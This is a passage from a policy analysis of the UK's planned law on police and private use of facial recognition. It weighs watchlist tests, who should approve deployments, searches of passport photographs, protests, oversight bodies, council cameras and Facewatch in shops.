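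Liberty would let the police put children on watchlists only for safeguarding concerns or serious risks of harm. The joint statement goes further and would let the police search for suspects only if they are adults. That would protect the 12-year-olds whom journalists found on watchlists, but it would also stop the police using a camera to find a 17-year-old who had committed a murder and posed no immediate danger. Liberty's version handles that case better if "serious risk of harm" includes harm already done, but a bill would need to say so.

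The groups would also require the police to use the most recent suitable photograph, and would ban them from loading a sketch or an e-fit, a face that a witness helps to assemble on a computer. There is little to say against this, because an e-fit shows a face as someone remembers it, and the software would compare it with thousands of real faces.

### What must connect a wanted person to the place?

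In intelligence-led policing, officers decide where to go by analysing information about crime and offenders instead of patrolling at random or waiting for calls. The information may concern one person, such as a tip that a suspect drinks in a certain pub, or be a map of last year's robberies. The Home Office has not said whether a map alone would be enough to justify using the cameras.

Suppose the police want to run the cameras for six hours on a Saturday in a town centre that has a lot of theft and violence. They have a watchlist of 1,000 people wanted in the surrounding county, but no information about where any of them will be. Suppose also that each person has a 1 in 500 chance of walking past that day. On average, two of them will. The chance that at least one will is

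1 − (499/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

The officers can honestly believe that wanted people "could be present", so the deployment passes. It would pass even if Parliament replaced "could be" with "are likely to be", because there is an 86 per cent chance that somebody on the list will turn up.

Under the joint statement's test, by contrast, the police could not put any of the 1,000 people on the list. Officers would need reasonable grounds to believe that each person "will be present" at the location, and the chance of that is 0.2 per cent for any one of them.

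Whether the test applies to the whole list or to each person on it matters more here than the choice between "could" and "will". If it applies to the whole list, every extra name makes the deployment easier to justify. With 10,000 names and the same odds, the police could expect 20 of them to walk past. If it applies to each person, officers need a separate reason for every name they add.

The word "intelligence" would not necessarily change the result. The town centre passes if crime statistics count as intelligence, but fails if the police need information about a particular person. The requirement that use be proportionate could still stop the deployment, for example if the list consisted mostly of people with unpaid fines, but the police already have to meet that requirement. On its own, the promised wording would be looser than the Met's current policy, which requires a crime hotspot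 to be at least in the top quarter of its area for crime. The government may well put a similar condition in the code of practice, but it has not said it will.

Parliament could choose a test in between. JUSTICE wants reasonable suspicion "tied to the specific deployment context", including the location and the watchlist. In its own submission, Liberty asked only for a reasonable expectation, based on intelligence, that the people sought "may be" there, which is much weaker than the test it endorsed in June. A bill could also require each person on the watchlist to have a recorded local connection, such as a home, a job or a recent offence nearby.

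The Croydon trial gives a rough idea of how many arrests such a rule would prevent. About 39 per cent of the offences behind the 173 arrests took place outside Croydon. If only a local offence had counted as a connection, the police might have made 60 or 70 fewer arrests. The drop would have been smaller if a local home or job had also counted.

The police have a good argument against the strictest test, which requires that a wanted person "will be present". If they knew where he would be, they could often send two officers to arrest him without using the cameras. The cameras are most useful when the police don't know where someone is. The test would limit the cameras to unusual cases, such as a kidnapper whom the police expect at a large station but cannot pick out in the crowd. The groups would consider that a success, since they want the technology used only in exceptional cases.

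### Who should approve a deployment?

At present the police approve their own deployments. The College of Policing says that a superintendent or more senior officer should authorise each one in writing. In an emergency, an inspector may start the cameras but must tell a superintendent as soon as practicable, and the superintendent then decides whether to continue.

In the consultation, the Home Office said that the law should require more senior approval for some uses, and asked whether police should ever need an independent body's permission. Its November announcement described a watchdog that would supervise forces and could take them to court, but did not say which body, if any, would approve deployments in advance.

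The EU requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each use before it begins. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and stop at once if refused. Big Brother Watch and the other groups want the same for England and Wales. Under their proposal, a superintendent would decide that the deployment was necessary and write a human rights impact assessment. The independent authority would then check the intelligence, the location, the effect on children and whether the police had tried anything less intrusive. JUSTICE would require advance approval only for the riskiest uses, which it says include live cameras.

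British law already has similar arrangements for other kinds of surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a senior judge must both approve the most intrusive warrants, which lawyers call the "double lock". Liberty cites this as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect, because those warrants mostly cover secret surveillance and the camera vans operate openly. But an afternoon of scanning in Oxford Street affects far more people than a warrant to read one suspect's messages.

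Workload is a weak objection to having judges approve each use of live cameras. Forces in England and Wales deployed them only about five times a week in the 21 months to September 2025. Even if the new vans quadrupled that number, a small team of judges could handle the requests. But the police ran about 690 retrospective searches a day in 2024, and Liberty accepts that independent approval of each one is not feasible.

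A better objection is that a judge might add little. The judge would see only the papers the police had prepared, and could not realistically check 17,000 names. A superintendent knows the town and has to answer for what goes wrong there. The value of independent approval also depends on the legal test. A judge who only had to ask whether wanted people "could be present" would approve nearly everything, including the Saturday deployment with no intelligence about anyone. With a stricter test, someone outside the force would be more willing than a superintendent to refuse, because they would have no arrest figures to improve.

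Senior police figures and the technology industry have said little in public about this choice. None of the police and industry comments that the Home Office published with its announcement mentioned judges or a minimum seriousness of offence.

Advance approval makes little sense for the phone app, because the officer decides whether to use it during a conversation. JUSTICE would require reasonable suspicion before an officer could "stop and scan" someone. Big Brother Watch (2026) thinks the app could be justified only in exceptional cases, and fears that officers will come to use it at protests, on the roads and during stop and search. The joint statement has no separate rules for the app, although the Met is now testing it on London's streets.

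### Passport and driving licence photographs

A retrospective search of police records cannot identify someone the police have never arrested. The government's passport data, which it keeps for 80 years, includes photographs of a much larger share of the population.

Home Office staff can already search passport and immigration photographs for the police. Under the department's published policy, the case must involve serious crime, national security or the protection of life, and the police must have exhausted less intrusive options. In the consultation, the Home Office raised the possibility of letting the police search these databases when a search of their own records has failed. It asked whether the law should limit such searches to serious offences, safeguarding, and identifying people who are injured, unwell or dead. It also asked whether a senior officer or an independent body should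 approve them.

The need for police to search passport photographs is easiest to see when nobody is under suspicion. If paramedics find an unconscious woman with no bag or phone, a search could identify her so that the hospital knows whom to call. Such searches could also identify a murderer who had no criminal record. In a survey for the ICO, 68 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with the police searching passport photographs, and 67 per cent with driving licences.

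Liberty opposes all such searches. It says people handed over these pictures so that they could travel or drive, and never expected to take part in "a digital identity parade". Someone who objects can avoid a street with a camera van, but would find it hard to go a lifetime without a passport or driving licence. A wider search would also put more innocent people at risk of a false match.

In February, JUSTICE said it would allow these searches as a last resort with independent approval, but it also signed the June statement, which would prohibit them outright. An absolute ban is simpler to enforce, but it would leave the unconscious woman unidentified. Writing the Home Office's existing conditions into an Act, and adding independent approval, would let police identify her and stop detectives from searching passport photographs for shoplifters.

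The choice may be made before the new law is passed. In February, JUSTICE asked ministers to remove a clause on police access to driving licence photographs from the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, arguing that it pre-empted the consultation.

Private databases of faces that companies have gathered indiscriminately from the internet raise fewer difficulties, because the people in them never gave the police a picture. Liberty and the joint statement would both bar the police from searching these databases. According to Liberty, Met computers accessed one of them, the search engine PimEyes, 2,337 times in three months.

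### Do protests need their own rule?

In its consultation, the Home Office suggested that the police might be justified in searching footage that shows a violent assault in a crowd at a protest. It suggested they might also use facial recognition before a protest if it helped to keep the event safe for most people. But it said the law should not deter anyone from joining a peaceful demonstration.

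Liberty says there is no balanced way to use facial recognition at a protest. People who march against the government have good reasons to want anonymity, it argues, and the United Nations advises police not to use biometrics to identify protesters remotely before, during or after a demonstration. Liberty also cites the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 report, in which 38 per cent of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where they knew the police were using the cameras.

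The joint statement takes a less absolute position than Liberty does. It would stop the police from using live cameras at protests to look for suspects or missing people, but would let them use the cameras to prevent an imminent attack. This exception seems sensible because someone planning to drive into a march threatens the right to protest far more than a camera does. But the police might come to describe ordinary disorder as an imminent threat, which is a reason to have a judge look at the evidence.

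A rule on protests would also have to cover protests that begin when the cameras are already running. If marchers turn into a street where a police van is scanning shoppers, officers will need to know whether they have to switch the cameras off. The Met's plan to install static cameras in the West End, which many London marches pass through, makes this situation more likely.

People can cover their faces to avoid identification, but the Crime and Policing Bill, which Parliament has been considering, would make it an offence to conceal one's identity at certain protests. JUSTICE objected to this proposal. If the police also used live cameras at those protests, people would have no lawful way to attend anonymously.

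### Software that reads behaviour or recognises belongings

A law limited to faces could soon be out of date. The consultation described an inferential tool that monitors a known suicide spot and alerts the police when someone paces up and down. It also described using object recognition to look through hundreds of hours of CCTV for a man in a jacket of a particular colour and style, a search that needs no biometric data.

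The police could use either a person's face or their clothes to follow them through a town. If the law covered only faces, a force that could not get approval to search for a man's face might search for his coat instead. Liberty therefore wants the framework to cover all these tools, along with software that recognises people by their voice or walk. Liberty also points to a police app that analyses number plate records to pick out "suspicious" journeys. JUSTICE would define the law's scope by what a tool does, so that Parliament would not have to name each new technology.

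A broad law could burden harmless police work. A detective looking for a red van used in a burglary should not need a judge's permission to search the footage with software. A sensible law could cover every tool but apply its strictest rules only to those that track or identify large numbers of people.

With emotion recognition, the main doubt is whether it works. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which Liberty quotes, says there is no scientific consensus that software can reliably infer complex emotions from physical traits, especially across different populations. A nervous passenger may be a thief or may be late for a train. The EU has banned such systems in workplaces and schools, but not for police on the street. Liberty would support a complete ban. Failing that, it would want the watchdog to refuse any tool that lacked scientific validity. A validity test would also block dubious products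 developed later, whatever their makers called them, but only if the watchdog had the expertise to apply it.

The government has moved some way towards its critics on whether one framework should cover several technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies". EconoTimes reports that, under the proposals, systems would have to be properly evaluated and based on sound science. William Webster considers it essential that Parliament can add other technologies later. He wrote in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's November statement that he expects facial recognition to spread into ordinary camera networks, body-worn video and drones. The consultation's alternative was for Parliament to consider each new technology separately, which would give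 MPs more control but could leave police use of a new technology unregulated for years.

### Scotland's promise to settle the law first

Police in England and Wales began using live facial recognition cameras a decade before the government promised a law. Scotland still has time to pass a law first. Its police have not yet deployed live cameras, and the justice secretary, Neil Gray, said in June 2026 that any use would have to be "lawful, effective, proportionate and grounded in respect for human rights", according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

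Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, asked in May for an Act so that the Scottish Parliament could set the limits before the police bought anything. He accused England and Wales of putting "the cart before the horse", though he thinks the technology could help with organised crime, terrorism and male violence against women. Gray replied that it would be "premature" to commit to legislation while the police were at least two years from a workable business case, and said he would study the English bill first.

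In the meantime, Scottish ministers call lawful use "an operational matter for Police Scotland", as O'Sullivan reported in November. The force would have to follow human rights and data protection law, and a statutory code of practice that Plastow's office oversees. Ministers could revise that code through regulations, which the Scottish Parliament could examine. Webster called the code "a poor substitute for primary legislation" and warned that, without an Act, the police themselves would decide what counts as necessary and proportionate. He said nothing prevents Police Scotland from buying and using the equipment, although he expected the force to go through a rights review designed by its oversight authority.

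Scotland's caution is partly a matter of timing. Police Scotland said in September 2025 that it would keep developing its plans, which include using the cameras in nightlife areas and to find vulnerable or missing people. If its business case takes two years and Westminster passes a law in that time, Scottish ministers may be able to see how the English law works before they have to decide on one of their own.

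## Who would enforce the rules, and would they reach shops and councils?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, can already order a police force to stop using facial recognition, but the watchdog the government has promised would have to ask a judge for such an order. The new body could still improve oversight, because it would specialise in this technology and enforce more specific rules. But ministers have described only some of its powers, and they have said even less about councils and shops, which now scan faces too.

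### Who oversees the police now

At least six public bodies oversee police use of facial recognition, an arrangement the Home Office calls a "patchwork". They differ most in what they can do when a police force ignores them.

| Body | What it oversees | Strongest step over facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| ICO | Any organisation's use of personal data | Order a force to stop, or fine it |
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | Police use of DNA and fingerprints; public surveillance cameras | Advise and report |
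| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Equality and human rights law | Serve a notice over the equality duty, or go to court |
| Forensic Science Regulator | The quality of forensic evidence | Issue a compliance notice if forensic work puts the justice system at substantial risk |
| Independent Office for Police Conduct | Complaints about the police | Investigate serious cases |
| Police inspectorate | How well forces perform | Publish its findings and recommendations |

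If a force cannot sufficiently reduce a high risk to people's rights, it has to consult the ICO before it starts using facial recognition. The ICO can warn the force about its plans. Once the force is using it, the ICO can issue a reprimand or an enforcement notice, which can require the force to stop. The force can appeal to a tribunal, and an appeal normally suspends the notice unless the ICO has declared it urgent.

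The ICO has mostly advised the police so far. In February 2026 it described its work on facial recognition to the Home Office, listing a formal opinion from 2019, guidance, checklists and audits. The only enforcement notice it listed was against Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of pictures of faces from the internet. Data protection law is also hard to apply to a particular camera van, because it allows the police to scan faces only if this is strictly necessary but sets no limit on how minor an offence may be or how long a watchlist may get.

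William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, has a more specialised job and weaker powers. Parliament gave his office specific duties over DNA and fingerprints, but the Home Office acknowledged in its consultation that facial images have no equivalent statutory oversight. He can visit a force and report what he sees, but he can't order it to switch off the cameras.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission can act against a public body that neglects its equality duty, and it can bring or join court cases, as it did in the challenge to the Met's policy. Its powers are most useful when there is evidence of discrimination. Such evidence is scarce for live cameras because the system deletes most of the faces it scans.

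Police forces sometimes stop using facial recognition without an order, as Essex Police did after researchers found unequal results. But that depends on the force accepting that it has a problem, and a regulator needs stronger powers to deal with forces that don't.

### What the ICO found when it audited five forces

On 18 August 2026, the ICO published an article about its audits of five police forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, as saying that despite some good practice, compliance was inconsistent and "significant improvements are still needed". She also said that a growing number of forces were adopting live facial recognition with no experience of using it in public places.

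The ICO wanted better training and more senior oversight of the staff who use the software. It also wanted clearer records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it. Forces needed to check their systems' accuracy and reduce the risk of bias. For retrospective searches, they also had to use images from appropriate sources and avoid keeping them for too long.

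The ICO found that forces complied better when using live cameras than when running retrospective searches. That is plausible, since a van in a high street attracts more attention from campaigners and journalists than a search at a detective's desk. But if the watchdog spends most of its time on the vans, it will miss problems in retrospective searches, which are far more common.

The ICO said that forces were "willing to engage and make changes", and it recommended that other forces learn from the findings. A recommendation is a reasonable response to poor record-keeping, but it leaves any force not among the five free to carry on as before until someone checks.

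### What the watchdog would do

In its consultation, the Home Office proposed a "one stop shop" for police use of biometric technologies. It would probably take over the work of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* supported that merger.

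Under the options in the consultation, the watchdog might publish codes of practice, set scientific standards, demand information from forces, investigate misuse and hacking, and publicly name forces that broke the rules. It might also issue compliance notices setting out what a force had to put right, and decide which new technologies the law should cover.

The Home Office's November announcement listed fewer powers, mentioning only advice, scrutiny and, in extreme cases, court action. Its formal response added that the body would be able to "monitor compliance and enforce standards", which could cover most of the powers originally proposed or very few of them.

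Under the consultation's proposal, anyone could complain to the watchdog "in order to inform their investigations", though this wording does not commit the watchdog to resolving the complaint. In Scotland, people who think the police have broken the biometrics code in handling their data can complain to the commissioner, who can investigate. Someone in Shaun Thompson's position in London can complain to the police, go to the ICO or sue. A single place to complain would help such people more than most of the structural changes, but the November announcement did not mention one.

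### A court injunction or a direct order

To get an injunction, the watchdog would have to collect evidence that a force was breaking the rules and put it before a judge. The judge would hear the force's reply and decide whether to ban it from using the technology. A force that ignored the ban would be in contempt of court. With a direct power, the watchdog could order the force to stop, and the force would have to go to court to challenge the order.

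The difference matters most before the dispute is settled. If a court took three months to decide, a force using the cameras as often as the Met did in the year to September 2025 would run about 50 more deployments and scan about 750,000 more faces before it had to stop. It would also make about 240 arrests, so a regulator that wrongly ordered a halt would do harm too.

The two powers differ less than they seem to. A judge can grant a temporary injunction within days in urgent cases, and Parliament could let an appeal suspend a direct order, as appeals usually do with the ICO's notices. A court also gives a chief constable some protection from a regulator who misunderstands an operation. But court cases are slow to prepare and expensive to lose, so a small regulator may avoid them.

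An injunction is also too drastic for most breaches. If a force kept putting its warning signs inside the zone of recognition, where people read them too late, few judges would ban its cameras, and the breach would hardly count as an extreme case. The watchdog would need a way to make the force move the signs.

Compliance notices would do that, and Webster (2026) proposed a scheme that starts with them in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*. For more serious breaches, the regulator would instruct the force to stop using the technology, and could ultimately enforce the instruction with an injunction. This seems better than relying on the court alone. The Forensic Science Regulator, one of the bodies due to merge, can already issue compliance notices to police forces, and it would be odd if the new watchdog could order a force to fix problems with its fingerprint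 laboratory but could not do the same for its watchlist.

Webster would go further and make it an offence to use these technologies outside the conditions set by law. The regulator could then prosecute. Webster took the idea from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which treats some kinds of surveillance as crimes unless the authorities follow its procedures. The Home Office's November announcement did not mention a new offence.

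### Who writes the code, and which regulator has the last word

The promised code of practice is meant to bind every force, but the ICO pointed out in February that regulators usually can't enforce a code directly. They have to show that an organisation broke the legislation behind it. If the code capped watchlists at 5,000 people and a force loaded 8,000, the regulator might still have to prove that the longer list broke a rule in the Act. Parliament could avoid this by putting a plain duty to follow the code in the Act.

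The two existing regulators disagree about who should write the code. Webster wants an independent regulator to own it and keep it up to date. The ICO would prefer the home secretary to be responsible, with Parliament's approval, because it thinks policymakers should settle any conflict between legal duties. The government's plan is closer to the ICO's view, since ministers will develop the code in consultation with the watchdog. This makes an elected politician answerable for the rules, but it also lets the department paying for the camera vans decide how strictly to limit them.

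Webster wants the watchdog to have "regulatory primacy" over law enforcement uses, but the ICO told the Home Office that it disagreed with giving all the proposed functions to a single body, because data protection law would still apply to every face the police scan.

A force could therefore get contradictory instructions. For example, the watchdog's code might allow police to look for people who had missed a court date over a minor offence, but the ICO might decide that scanning a whole high street to find them was not strictly necessary. The ICO proposes putting precise rules in the Act so that both regulators apply the same ones. It also wants a legal right to be consulted on codes, and written agreements about who handles what.

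Simply removing the ICO from policing could also put at risk the free flow of personal data from the European Union, which allows it because it considers British data protection adequate. The ICO warned that the EU could change its mind if the new law weakened existing protections or reduced the ICO's oversight of the police. The police rely on shared European data to investigate crime.

### What Webster still wants to know

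Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the government's plan in a statement on 17 November 2026, partly because it included several things he had asked for. He was pleased that the framework would extend across public services and that businesses would get their own code. He thought a single oversight body should help to clear up a "cluttered regulatory landscape".

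Most of his questions were about whether the watchdog could do its job. He asked about its resources, what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice, and how national technical standards would emerge. He had asked for powers of audit and inspection in February, and in November he still needed more detail to judge whether the watchdog could carry out audits.

By law, only the Commissioner can consider police applications to keep the DNA and fingerprints of people who have been arrested but not charged. Webster's post was vacant for a significant period before he took it up, and a considerable backlog built up. He wants the law to let deputies act for the new regulator. Otherwise, one resignation could leave the police without an effective watchdog while the number of facial recognition vans is growing.

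### Cameras run by councils

The consultation proposed a law covering only law enforcement organisations, including police forces and the National Crime Agency, as well as bodies such as the Environment Agency and Border Force when they enforce the law. EconoTimes reported that the government added other public bodies in November, but only for law enforcement and some safeguarding work.

Councils are the most important test of that wording, because they run many of the country's street cameras. Preston has turned on facial recognition in 130 cameras and North Tyneside in 193, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). Neither council consulted the public first.

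North Tyneside uses watchlists on all 193 cameras and adds people at the request of Northumbria Police. Statewatch's June list of forces using live facial recognition did not include Northumbria, so counting police vans understates how many forces can search for people with the technology. The council also uses the cameras to look for vulnerable people and to "track suspicious persons and activity". Many of the cameras are in housing blocks, to deal with anti-social behaviour. The Home Office survey found limited support for police facial recognition in residential streets, and cameras in housing blocks are even nearer to people's homes.

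Preston council says its only watchlist is on an indoor camera at a contact centre, where it is used to spot people banned from the town hall. Residents go to the centre for help with welfare and benefits. Lancashire Police officers can view the council's live camera feeds during an investigation.

The promised Act would probably cover North Tyneside's searches for the police. Preston's list is for keeping banned people out of a public building, which may be neither law enforcement nor safeguarding. A council is also not a business, so this camera could be covered by neither the Act nor the business code. Anti-social behaviour raises a similar problem, because some of it is not a crime.

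More councils are interested. In June 2026, Harlow announced a new camera network with facial recognition. Hammersmith and Fulham has planned live facial recognition cameras at ten busy places as part of a £3.2 million investment, but they were not working by August. It is hard to count the councils involved. Cambridgeshire, Blaby and Buckinghamshire told the website Comparitech that they were using facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they were not. A public register would be a cheap way to show which councils use it.

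Some of the pressure for rules comes from councils. In *Councils call for more regulation amid facial recognition rollout*, Peters (2026) reported in September that councils across England wanted more regulation as their use of the technology increased. Members of a Local Government Association committee had earlier raised concerns about privacy and disproportionate effects, and proposed guidance encouraging councillors to consult residents. In its response to the Home Office consultation, the Association favoured broad principles that oversight bodies could adapt without waiting for new legislation. Campaigners distrust such flexibility when the police ask for it, and would probably object to it here too.

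### Facewatch and the shops

Shops use facial recognition mainly against theft. Facewatch, which supplies it to several chains, compares customers' faces with a list of suspected offenders and alerts staff to a possible match. Staff then decide what to do, much as police officers do after an alert from a camera van.

SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes two cases of the technology's use going wrong. In one, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London ordered Warren Rajah to leave and took his shopping after mistaking him for the person the system had flagged. Rajah had to send Facewatch a copy of his passport and a photograph of his face to prove he was not on its list. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

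In April 2025 a B&M store in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. On that visit he had bought a £7 packet of cat treats, and the shop's CCTV confirmed that he had paid. He refused B&M's offer of a £25 voucher, and Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO on his behalf.

Facewatch blamed human error in both cases, and it may well be right, but the errors were different. Staff confused Rajah with another customer after an alert, whereas the accusation against Long was itself false, so even a perfect algorithm would have flagged him. The government has promised independent tests of the software police use, but such tests would have helped neither man. Shops also need rules on how much evidence they must have before they put someone on a watchlist, and on how quickly they must correct a mistake.

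In November 2026 Facewatch was introducing Facewatch Live, which can send pictures of shop customers directly to the police without the customers' knowledge, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026). Shops often complain that the police ignore prolific thieves, and the service could help officers to identify them. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called it "cowboy policing by private companies". She expects shops to submit pictures with little context, and the police to search through thousands of them for a match with blurred CCTV.

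Carlo also said that an ICO investigation into the Met's use of a similar platform found that individual officers had used it without authorisation or oversight, and had unlawfully shared personal information about three children. If so, a code that binds only the shops would not address misuse by the police.

### One set of rules, or two?

Webster made the fullest case for a single regime in February. He said that a law limited to law enforcement would create a "perverse two-tier system", with tight rules for the police and weak ones for everyone else, even though the police increasingly use other people's cameras. The police own few public surveillance systems. Councils run many of them, and officers can also get pictures from shops and household doorbells. In *Two cameras, two rules*, Page also argued for consistent standards in public spaces, whoever operates the camera. JUSTICE wanted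 the law to cover all public bodies engaged in law enforcement, including councils.

Police could get round their own limits by relying on scans done by others. If Parliament banned them from scanning a high street for suspected shoplifters, they could wait for the shops there to do it and send them the pictures. Under the government's plan, the Act may stop a force from using a council in this way, but it is less clear that anything would stop it from using a supermarket.

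There are also good reasons to treat shops differently. A police officer can arrest someone, while a shop can usually only refuse to serve them. The Human Rights Act binds police forces and councils directly, but not supermarkets. The government's formal response refers to the "distinct legal and operational contexts" of the police and the private sector.

A single rule on how serious an offence must be would also be hard to write. If it were strict enough to satisfy the groups that signed the June joint statement, it would end the use of facial recognition against shoplifting, which is the main reason shops have it. Some campaigners would welcome that. But if ministers wanted shops to keep using it, they would have to loosen the rule for everyone, including the police.

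The ICO's objection is procedural. It told the Home Office to concentrate on law enforcement first, because private use raises wider questions that need their own consultation and parliamentary debate. The consultation had suggested a compromise under which other organisations would have "due regard" to the police rules without being bound by them. The ICO thought this could cause uncertainty unless the government explained who would supervise the arrangement, and Webster thought it too weak.

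Ministers have chosen two sets of rules, with measures to keep them consistent. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had revealed little when a parliamentary committee asked her whether the bill would extend to private use. She referred to case law, common law powers and data protection duties, according to Biometric Update's *UK home secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

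Two codes could work if they shared the safeguards that matter to anyone whose face a camera scans, such as tested software, clear signs, evidence before a name goes on a list, and a fast way to get it removed. The codes could still differ on when to use the cameras. Parliament would also need a rule for pictures passed between the police and councils or shops. For example, it could bar the police from asking a council or shop to run a search that the police could not lawfully run themselves.

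The ICO is the obvious candidate to enforce the business code, because it already regulates shops. Giving the job to the new watchdog would put police and private cameras under one specialist body, but the watchdog may struggle to inspect 43 police forces, and this would add thousands of shops to its workload.
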